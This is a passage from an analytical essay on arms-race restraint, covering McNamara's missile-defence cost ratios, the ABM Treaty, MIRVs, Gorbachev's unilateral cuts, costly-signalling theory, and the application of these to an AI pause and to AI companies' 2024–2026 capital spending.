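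McNamara's argument depended less on price than on Soviet determination. He thought it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviets would do whatever was needed to keep their deterrent. In a war started by the Soviets, the light defence would cut American deaths from 100 million to 15 million if they had not responded to it, but only to 90 million if they had added 200 mobile missiles. In a companion memorandum with the same title, he estimated that those missiles would cost about $10 billion over ten years. Each country would therefore spend about $10 billion, and Americans would be little safer. A heavier defence, covering 50 cities, would cost $19.4 billion. The Soviets could counter it for about $20 billion, and 75 million Americans would still die.

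These numbers were uncertain. A declassified American paper published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows that the estimated cost of a defence against Chinese missiles fell from $8-10 billion to about $3 billion in a single year. But the cost of McNamara's two schemes against a Soviet attack had risen to $12.2 billion and $21.7 billion by 1967, according to Time's *The ABM*. During the debate over Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the ratio was no longer a sound objection, because technology and costs change. That is a fair criticism of treating the ratio as constant, but such changes can also hurt the defender. In 1959 the US Army wanted to deploy an earlier system, Nike-Zeus, for $13-14 billion. McNamara reckoned that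 most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was working.

### The ABM Treaty

McNamara recommended against defending cities from a Soviet attack and asked President Johnson to open talks on limiting missile defences. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why such defences were destabilising. A caption published by the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) adds that Kosygin had no authority to bargain and that Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles before they negotiated.

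Johnson then approved a thin defence. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, replaced the plan with Safeguard, a system to protect missile silos. Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. So when serious negotiations began, the American government could not count on Congress to pay for a large defence, whatever the ratio was.

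The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The Americans built one in North Dakota and shut it in 1976, within months of completing it.

In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Colin Gray (1982), a strategist who favoured a larger American nuclear programme, doubts that Soviet leaders ever accepted the American reasoning. He argues that the treaty suited Moscow because it closed off a competition in which the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind. He also thinks Soviet planners were less sure than American scientists that Soviet missiles could get past Safeguard. If he is right, the Soviets signed because they might lose the race, whereas McNamara had wanted a treaty because neither side could win it. Both motives involve cost, and the two sides can have different motives for an agreement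 so long as each prefers it to racing.

To block the obvious ways round its limits, the treaty also banned launchers that reload quickly, interceptors that carry several warheads, and any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It also restricted large radars, which take years to build. When the Soviet Union started building one at a forbidden site near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, American satellites found it in 1983, before it was operating. The Soviets later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

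In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, mainly to build defences against countries with few missiles, such as North Korea. McNamara had seen the appeal of such a defence in 1966, when he estimated that a light system costing about $4 billion could prevent any American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles. The cost of defence relative to offence favours restraint only against a rival that can afford to respond by building more missiles.

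### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile sends to different targets. After the main engines burn out, a small manoeuvring stage carries the warheads onward and adjusts its course before releasing each one.

The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968 and put them on Minuteman III, a land-based missile, in 1970 and on Poseidon, a submarine missile, in 1971. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* shows that the idea is older than its often-stated purpose of overwhelming the missile defence around Moscow. Planners in 1961 and 1962 found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, so they proposed splitting each missile's payload. McNamara supported MIRVs partly because they let him refuse the generals' requests for many more launchers, so the effort to limit launchers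 helped increase the number of warheads years before any treaty.

Adding a warhead through the Poseidon programme cost roughly a tenth to a thirtieth as much as building a new land-based missile. McNamara budgeted $3.2 billion over five years to put Poseidon on 31 submarines with 16 missiles each, or 496 missiles in all. Each could carry ten warheads and would replace an older missile that could strike only one target, so the programme would add 4,464 separately aimed warheads at about $0.7 million apiece. The true cost per added warhead may be twice as high, because the budget stops in 1972, before the work was complete. A new land-based missile with one warhead would have cost $15 million, or $21 million with its share of development if the United States built 300.

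Counting warheads exaggerates the gain, however, because the new ones were much smaller. In 1967 the Pentagon official Paul Nitze compared ten warheads of 50 kilotons with one of ten megatons. The ten could destroy ten times as many airfields and other soft targets, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. Better accuracy later removed much of the smaller warheads' disadvantage against silos.

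### Why the Interim Agreement left warheads free

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not want to give up a technology in which the United States led. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the Americans had a significant advantage. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American negotiators, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

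Inspection was a real difficulty, and delay made it worse. Satellites and radar could probably have detected forbidden flight tests, but a missile in its silo looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or ten. A test ban would have worked only if both sides had agreed to it before either had finished testing. By June 1969 the Americans had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman and planned 21 more over the following year. Senator Edward Brooke urged an immediate moratorium, but Kissinger advised Nixon that it would limit his options.

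In April 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple warheads (MIRVs) that the other was almost sure to refuse. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviets had not yet tested MIRVs and did not want to give up the chance, so they proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. The historian Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk (2016), concludes that concerns about inspection were "hardly decisive" and that the Nixon government mainly wanted freedom of action. An official advisory committee had told the government that a test ban could be monitored without inspectors.

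The physicist Herbert York, who had worked on weapons policy, thought that nobody could have stopped MIRVs, because several separate lines of research led to them. Leitenberg replies that developing a weapon and deploying it are different decisions, and that officials chose to deploy MIRVs for reasons they could state. Events after 1972 support him on one point, since the Nixon government kept deploying MIRVs even though the treaty had removed most of the defences they supposedly had to penetrate.

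The launcher limits were easier to accept. The United States, at least, had already stopped building more launchers. By Kieninger's figures, the limits allowed it 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, against 1,607 and 740 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger's 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, points out that the Pentagon had chosen the American total years earlier for its own reasons. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, defined a quantitative race as one in which arms grow by at least 5% a year for three years, and dated the last such race between the two countries to 1961–68.

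### Launchers and warheads, 1970 to 1985

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, while the Soviets had about 3,700 in all. Soviet engineers caught up sooner than Nixon and Kissinger expected. From 1974 the Soviet Union put MIRVs on land-based missiles, several of them far larger than Minuteman, and added about 500 warheads a year.

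| Year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1980 | 1,054 | 2,150 | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| 1985 | 1,030 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 6,400 |

Most of the American increase was at sea. After the conversion to Poseidon, the submarine fleet carried more than 5,000 warheads, although the number of launchers hardly changed. Soviet submarines carried perhaps 2,500 warheads by 1985.

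Putting several warheads on each land-based missile gave both sides a new reason to fire first in a crisis, before losing their missiles on the ground. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If the attacker's missiles carry one warhead each, it uses two missiles to destroy one. If they carry ten each, a single missile can destroy five. If those five carry three warheads each, the attacker has used ten warheads to destroy fifteen.

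According to Potter (1977), scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advised the Pentagon, anticipated the objection in 1962. In a memorandum of December 1966, McNamara described a greater threat than he expected, in which 200 large Soviet missiles with six warheads each, together with more accurate small missiles, would destroy all but 90 Minuteman missiles by 1974. The threat took several years longer to develop, but the 308 largest Soviet missiles, with ten warheads each, eventually carried 3,080 warheads, more than the 2,108 needed to aim two at each of the 1,054 American silos.

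### Whether MIRVs weakened the United States

Kieninger calls MIRV a self-defeating mistake. William Hyland, who worked on Nixon's National Security Council staff, later wrote that the decision to leave it unconstrained had changed relations between the two powers "to the detriment of American security" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Kissinger conceded in a 1983 essay that multiple warheads had made the traditional SALT approach obsolete and were bound to restore the attacker's advantage. The underlying error was to treat a lead of about four years as permanent. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads once the technology was available, so the Soviet Union stood to gain more from MIRV than the United States, which had introduced it.

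Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* argues that arms control was partly to blame for multiple warheads, because limits on launchers encouraged both sides to fill each missile with warheads. That may well be true of later Soviet deployments, but it explains little about the American programme, which the Pentagon approved in 1964 and tested more than a year before the arms control talks opened.

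Gray rejected the argument that American restraint would have produced Soviet restraint. He wrote that Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans and an established aim of destroying enemy forces. Soviet forces did look for tactical answers to particular American weapons, but in his view the programmes responded much more to the overall size of the American defence effort. On this view, the Soviets might have deployed MIRVs even if the Americans had waited. His evidence is the Soviet build-up of the 1970s, but that came after the American deployment, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. A mutual test ban would also have restricted the Soviets directly, whatever their doctrine.

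The damage was smaller than many Americans feared at the time. Some intelligence projections were that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number it turned out to have. MIRVs made American silos vulnerable, but they also multiplied the power of American submarines, which were hard to find. An attack that destroyed every silo would have left the submarines at sea with thousands of warheads.

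### Limits on inputs and limits on capability

The ABM Treaty restricted both the number of interceptors and the ways of getting more out of each one, while the Interim Agreement restricted only launchers. This difference explains why missile defence stayed limited while multiple warheads spread. Cost alone does not explain it, because MIRVs were also expensive. Both governments broadly kept within the launcher limits, even after the agreement expired in 1977, but the number of warheads per launcher multiplied. A limit on compute would also freeze the expensive input, and better training methods could then get more out of each unit of it.

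The comparison with AI would be too hopeful if an AI developer can improve its methods in ways a rival can't observe. MIRVs needed dozens of flight tests over open ocean, so for a few years a rival could have verified a ban. The comparison would also be too hopeful if each gain in AI capability brings in revenue. Missiles earn nothing, and once a country can destroy its rival's cities several times over, another warhead adds little except against other missiles.

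The MIRV precedent could be too pessimistic a guide to an AI pause in one respect. For about four years, only the United States deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles, which was long enough to make the lead look worth protecting. If AI rivals can copy an advance within months, a government has less to lose by agreeing to limit it.

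## Soviet unilateral restraint, 1985 to 1991, and what makes a signal credible

The United States deployed missiles with multiple warheads without finding out whether the Soviet Union would have held back if the United States had done so first. Between 1985 and 1991 the two countries tried holding back several times, and the Soviet Union usually went first. The other side did not reciprocate the first attempt, but by 1991 each country was withdrawing thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty.

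A state that holds back wants its rival to trust it, but so does a state that plans to cheat. A *costly signal* is an action that shows an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. Cost has so far meant the cost of racing, but a signal of restraint depends on the cost of holding back, which is mostly the security that a state gives up.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

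Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and on 6 August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests. The halt was to last until January, or longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times, and the Soviet Union held no tests for about nineteen months, while the United States carried out more than twenty. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, after an American test that month.

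Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, attribute the American refusal partly to timing. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, whereas the Soviet programme had slowed. Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop America from catching up. Some American officials also suspected Gorbachev of trying to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. They may have been right, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit lists American directed-energy weapons as something that test limits could constrain.

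The moratorium cost the Soviet Union little money, and Gorbachev could end it whenever he liked. American officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Gorbachev also weakened the signal by writing to Reagan only a day before announcing the moratorium publicly. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". The Americans behaved in much the same way, inviting Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada and hurrying to tell reporters before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

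Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive talks about testing. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in measuring nuclear explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that capped the size of underground blasts. But Reagan had proposed in 1984, before Gorbachev took office, that the two countries visit each other's test sites, so the talks might have revived without the moratorium.

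### Missiles in 1987 and tanks in 1988

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was negotiated, but Gorbachev made most of the concessions. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also cover strategic weapons and missile defence. He later agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile that his generals said fell below the treaty's range limit.

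The Soviet sacrifice was smaller than it looks from the numbers. Longer-range Soviet missiles could still hit any city in western Europe, and the treaty removed the American Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Reversing course would have been slow, though, because both sides cut up their missiles in front of foreign inspectors, who then stayed to watch a missile factory in each country. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Some critics, including Henry Kissinger, worried that the treaty would leave western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet army.

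A year later, at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, and 10,000 tanks, roughly a quarter of those west of the Urals. He would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. He asked for nothing in return. The Warsaw Pact would still have far more tanks than NATO, but a surprise attack on West Germany would be harder. Rebuilding the divisions would take a long time, and satellites would probably detect it.

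Washington was divided. The National Security Archive describes the change from Reagan to George H. W. Bush the following month as a transition "from doves to hawks", because Bush's advisers trusted Gorbachev less. *The Gorbachev Challenge*, a Time article (Isaacson, 1988), treated the speech as part of a contest, presenting it as a chance for Bush to "recapture the initiative". Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. In May, after the government had spent months reviewing its policy, Bush responded by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops on other countries' soil in Europe.

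### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it raised the question of who would control the country's short-range nuclear weapons, many of them outside Russia. This time the United States acted first. On 27 September Bush announced that it would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

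A treaty would have taken years. Bidgood and Revill find that states often act alone when a danger is too urgent for negotiation, and neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted unsecured warheads. But without a treaty there were no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its withdrawals.

Gorbachev's reply in October also included another halt to nuclear testing, this time for a year. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September of that year. A Soviet halt was no harder to reverse in 1991 than in 1985, but the Americans now trusted Moscow more and had less need to test new weapons. Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both sides have reached a similar stage of modernisation. Their advice rests on only three cases, but the two moratoriums fit it.

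### How the cuts could have built trust

Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks to cooperate, and applies this to Gorbachev. The tank cuts illustrate the condition. A government that meant only to defend itself could spare six tank divisions in central Europe and might get American cuts in return, while one that meant to invade would be disbanding its invasion force. The 1985 moratorium was a weaker signal because either kind of government could have kept it up for nineteen months at little risk.

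American opinion of Gorbachev improved, partly because of his tank cuts, but also because during 1989 he finished withdrawing from Afghanistan and let communist governments in eastern Europe fall. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, even argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. Another explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition, which would make its restraint a clear case of cost ending a race.

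### Economic burden or new ideas

Nobody knew exactly what the Soviet armed forces cost, including most of the Soviet leadership. The published budget was about 20 billion roubles. In May 1989 Gorbachev put the cost at 77 billion, about 9% of national output. The CIA estimated 15–17% for the mid-1980s, when the United States spent about 6%. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the true share was 20%. The estimates differ partly because Soviet planners set prices by decree, so a tank's price was a poor measure of the resources needed to build it.

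The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in the winter of 2000–01 that this burden, together with slowing growth and isolation from the world economy, explains most of the Soviet retreat. They thought new ideas mattered, but mainly because the old policy had become so expensive. Officials who didn't share Gorbachev's ideals also accepted that the policy had to change.

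Their critics reply that a heavy burden doesn't determine how a leader responds. Robert English, who has written on the reformers around Gorbachev, argued that a more conservative leader could have muddled through for years. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, considers Gorbachev's personality and reforming ideas at least as important as outside pressure. Unlike earlier leaders, who had taken a close interest in nuclear weapons, Gorbachev had made his career in agriculture and hardly dealt with such weapons until he joined the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, about five years before he came to power.

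Saving money does not easily explain the order of Gorbachev's steps. He began with nuclear testing and intermediate-range missiles, which were a small part of the military budget, and left soldiers and tanks, which cost far more, until the end of 1988. The CIA estimated that military spending kept rising until that year. He may have hoped that the earlier steps would save money indirectly, by persuading the Americans not to start an expensive race in space weapons. Even so, the burden of military spending better explains why he wanted relief than why he took these particular risks to get it.

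Whether poverty forced the Soviet cuts affects what Washington could have learned from them. If it did, an aggressive Soviet government would have made the same cuts, then resumed the race once the economy recovered. Some of Bush's advisers feared this. So the cost of racing can produce restraint but make it less informative about a rival's intentions. Intentions matter less if the cost is permanent, but in 1988 nobody could be sure that the Soviet economy would not recover.

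### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their signals credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. A president who makes a public promise ties his hands if voters would punish him for breaking it.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these definitions combine two separate distinctions. A sender can incur the cost when sending the signal or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender does afterwards. This allows four combinations, of which Fearon had covered two.

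| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Instalment | Later | No | Guarding and staffing the base |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays for breaking its word | A public promise |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters |

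The shelters are an example of a signal that supports a threat to fight. Building them costs money immediately but reduces the losses if war comes, so a government that has built them would lose less by carrying out its threat. A reducible cost can also support a promise of restraint, as with a deposit that the holder returns only if the depositor keeps the promise.

A signal that relies on instalment costs is weaker when the sender can stop incurring them. Quek points out that the sender may then need another way to tie its hands. The Soviet test moratorium relied on instalment costs. Each month without a test delayed Soviet weapons work a little, but nothing committed Gorbachev to another month.

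In December 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults to test whether such signals persuade people. All four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. The participants were online volunteers judging hypothetical signals with nothing at stake. The wider evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants played for stakes, and they were no more likely to give way to a sender who had incurred sunk costs than to one who hadn't. Quek also cites a historian's review of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that leaders' fear of public embarrassment had decided any of them.

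### Why an exploiter will pay the same price

Suppose a state promises not to take advantage of its rival. A restrained state intends to keep the promise, while an exploiter intends to break it once the rival relaxes. If the rival believes the promise, a restrained state gains 4 and an exploiter gains 10, though an exploiter would also gain 4 if it kept its word. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, neither type of state gains anything. The table shows what each type ends up with after sending different signals that the rival believes.

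| Signal | Restrained state | Exploiter that keeps its word | Exploiter that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Sunk cost of 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Sunk cost of 7 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Penalty of 7 for breaking the promise | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Force cut that costs 1 and makes exploitation worth 8 less | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At a sunk cost of 3, both states send the signal. At 7, only the exploiter does, because it still comes out ahead and the restrained state would not. Above 10, neither state sends it. No sunk cost makes the signal worthwhile for the restrained state but not for the exploiter.

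Sunk costs can work better as signals for threats than for promises of restraint, because a state that cares a lot about a piece of territory will often sacrifice more to keep it than a state that is bluffing. When states promise restraint, a dishonest state has more to gain from being believed than an honest one.

By contrast, a penalty that falls only on exploitation deters it if the penalty is above 6, because the exploiter would get 10 minus the penalty instead of the 4 it gets by keeping its word. Both kinds of state then make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe even though the penalty does not show which kind it faces. A deposit of more than 6, forfeited on exploitation, would have the same effect.

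The force cut, like the withdrawal of Soviet tank divisions, removes some of the means of exploitation. It can also reveal intentions, as a simple example of Kydd's condition shows. An exploiter that could get 5 by keeping its tanks and intimidating its neighbours would refuse to give them up for 3. A restrained state has no such use for them and would accept.

If exploitation would bring 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 96 to deter it. A force cut that makes exploitation worth 8 less would still leave the exploiter with 92.

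### Promising not to misuse an AI lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The rivals might fear that the United States would use such AI to threaten their survival, and they might attack first. The United States would therefore be promising not to misuse a lead in AI. That promise doesn't require the United States or anyone else to pause.

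Patell and Guest call the jump from 10 to 100 the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that has much more powerful AI and an economy transformed by it. Governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it.

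The other difficulty, called the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A president may mean what he says and then lose an election, or may find dominance more tempting once it is within reach. In the model, the rival compares the loss from fighting now with the loss from being exploited later, multiplied by the chance of exploitation. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from exploitation, it attacks when it sees more than a 10% chance that today's restrained government will turn aggressive. The Soviet coup attempt shows why a government might worry about this. If the plotters had succeeded, Gorbachev's promises would have meant little, though his successors would still have had to rebuild the missiles.

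Uncertainty makes the rival easier to reassure. The 10% threshold applies to a rival that is certain of American dominance if it does nothing. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country such dominance, and a 50% chance that the United States would get there if so. The chance that the United States would then abuse its position can be as high as 40% before war looks worthwhile, because 50% × 50% × 40% is 10%. The promise therefore needs to change the rival's beliefs much less, and it may not need to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. This is why Patell and Guest find restraint more feasible under realistic uncertainty than in the extreme case they start from. Uncertainty could also weaken their argument, since a rival might wrongly believe that the United States is close to dominance and strike when it had nothing to fear.

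Several of their proposals are meant to penalize exploitation itself. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But collateral large enough to deter a future superpower may be more than any Congress would hand over today, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

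Making exploitation impossible would be more reassuring than promising to refrain from it, much as disbanding a tank division is more reassuring than promising not to use it. Developers might build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, but they can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no other system existed in secret. Harmless-looking research could also produce weapons. AI systems are harder to count than tanks, and they can help design their successors. Patell and Guest reason from models and proposals, with no record of such a promise working, and they claim only that the strategy deserves comparison with others.

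A pause would avoid some of these difficulties. If it held, nobody would gain overwhelming power during it, so a penalty that hurt at the start would still hurt later. A country would be tempted to cheat for a head start, which is probably worth less than dominance already achieved. But the type-shift problem would remain, and a country that paused would give up progress that Patell and Guest's proposal lets it keep.

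### Signals from AI companies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. Test facilities are a sunk cost. Tracking how chips are used in data centres is an instalment cost, because the work is ongoing. Making models more interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their answers, costs a company money up front that it may recover later.

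Most of these are weak evidence of restraint by the test in the last table. A company determined to win the race could also afford a test facility, and might want one to improve its products. Chip tracking is more useful because what it shows outsiders could help them verify a pause, even if the tracking cost nothing.

CSET's most relevant example is Anthropic, which had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held back its release until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET treats the lost revenue as an instalment cost and the delay as a signal of restraint. The delay is better evidence, since a racing company wants to be first to market. But Anthropic kept the model, went on developing it and could release it at any time, so the delay resembled the Soviet test moratorium more than the tank cuts. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently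 from governments and that not all signals are intentional. A rival government might see a company's delay as caution, technical trouble or preparation for a bigger release, and the same doubt applies to the company pauses of 2026.

### When signals show resolve

Costly signals can also make a race worse. A government that fears looking weak will want to show it is willing to compete, and the obvious way is to build more of whatever the race is about. During the Berlin crisis in July 1961, John F. Kennedy asked Congress for larger forces and a civil defence programme that included shelters. In Quek's reading, the shelters made Kennedy's threat to fight more credible by reducing the losses the United States would suffer if he carried it out. Carl Spaatz, an American general, thought Soviet shelters would be one of the best indications of Soviet intentions, and Soviet leaders could have drawn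 the same conclusion about American shelters.

In August 1961 Khrushchev ended the moratorium on nuclear tests, which Reagan's officials still remembered in 1985. He had told his scientists about the decision before Kennedy gave his speech calling for fallout shelters, so the shelter plan did not cause it. Each government was preparing to look tough before it had seen what the other would do.

In Richardson's equations, a state reacts the same way to its rival's arms whether the rival bought them to fight or to send a signal. A government that buys AI chips to show it won't be left behind gives its rival the same reason to buy more as a government that plans to dominate.

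Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but that tying hands carries a greater risk of war, because a leader who has promised not to back down finds it harder to back down. A leader who promises to win the AI race likewise finds it harder to stop. In the earlier trust dilemma, each side got 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. If the domestic penalty for breaking the promise takes 2 from the leader's payoff, mutual restraint is worth only 4, and the leader will race even if certain that the other side has stopped.

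## Spending in the AI race, 2024 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest operators of data centres, have nearly tripled their capital spending in two years. By comparison, British naval spending rose by about half in the five years before the First World War. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' total for 2026 at more than $720 billion. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, here mostly chips, servers and the buildings that hold them. The question in this section is whether the financial cost has slowed anyone down.

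### Capital spending by the four largest companies

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which draws on their earnings reports. That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Their spending in the first nine months of the year rose from $257 billion in 2025 to $497 billion in 2026, according to a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

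| $ billion | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent, January–September 2026 | Analysts' forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 176 | 299 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 | 322 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83 | 212 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 106 | 205 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 497 | 1,038 |

The 2027 forecasts come from a report by the credit-rating agency Fitch, as cited in the German article *KI-Anleihen* (2026). Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet has said only that its spending will "increase significantly".

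SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, which would bring the five companies' total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). By comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. Later that year it said it would exceed that amount. Amazon spent more than the original pledge in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

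These totals overstate what goes into the race for better models. About $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division, which rents computers to all kinds of customers. A training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, accounts for little of the spending. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of hardware and energy grew about 2.4-fold. They estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train, and that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. A billion dollars is less than 1% of the four companies' annual capital spending, though experiments and failed runs add to the cost.

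### OpenAI's compute bill

OpenAI rents much of its *compute*, the chips and computing work that AI models need. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the rest of the July plan. From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion and spend $856 billion on compute and $262 billion on everything else, leaving it $278 billion short. In May it had expected a shortfall of $305 billion. The plan depends on yearly revenue rising nearly tenfold, from $36 billion to $350 billion.

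OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It also expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But at the end of November its sales were running at $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report (carried in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). To reach $105 billion, OpenAI would have to average about twice the November rate in 2027.

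OpenAI can afford to wait for the revenue. It said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover about three years of losses at the rate it expects for 2027. After that its bills get harder to pay, because it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

### Why a bigger bill has not stopped them

A company that sells what it builds gets part of its bid back. Let r be the share of a raise that sales repay whether or not the company wins. Costanza's rule for the dollar auction, in which p is the chance of winning and V the prize, becomes

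p > (1 − r) × (new bid − old bid) / V.

Suppose a company is considering a $100 billion data-centre programme, and being first to some future AI system is worth $1 trillion. To break even, the company needs a 10% chance of winning if it has no sales, or 2.5% if sales repay 75% of the cost.

OpenAI's July plan forecasts that revenue will cover an average of 75% of its spending over five years. The forecast was meant for investors, and the last data centre may earn less than the first. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival among the specialist AI developers, is much closer to breaking even. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, against about $13.5 billion for OpenAI, and its revenue was higher than OpenAI's $10 billion. Once revenue covers the full cost of a data centre (r = 1), a company would build it even if it had no rivals.

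Unlike bidders in the auction, several AI companies can profit at once, and their sales pay for further spending. O'Neill's way out of the auction requires a fixed budget, but an AI company's budget depends on how well its next model sells.

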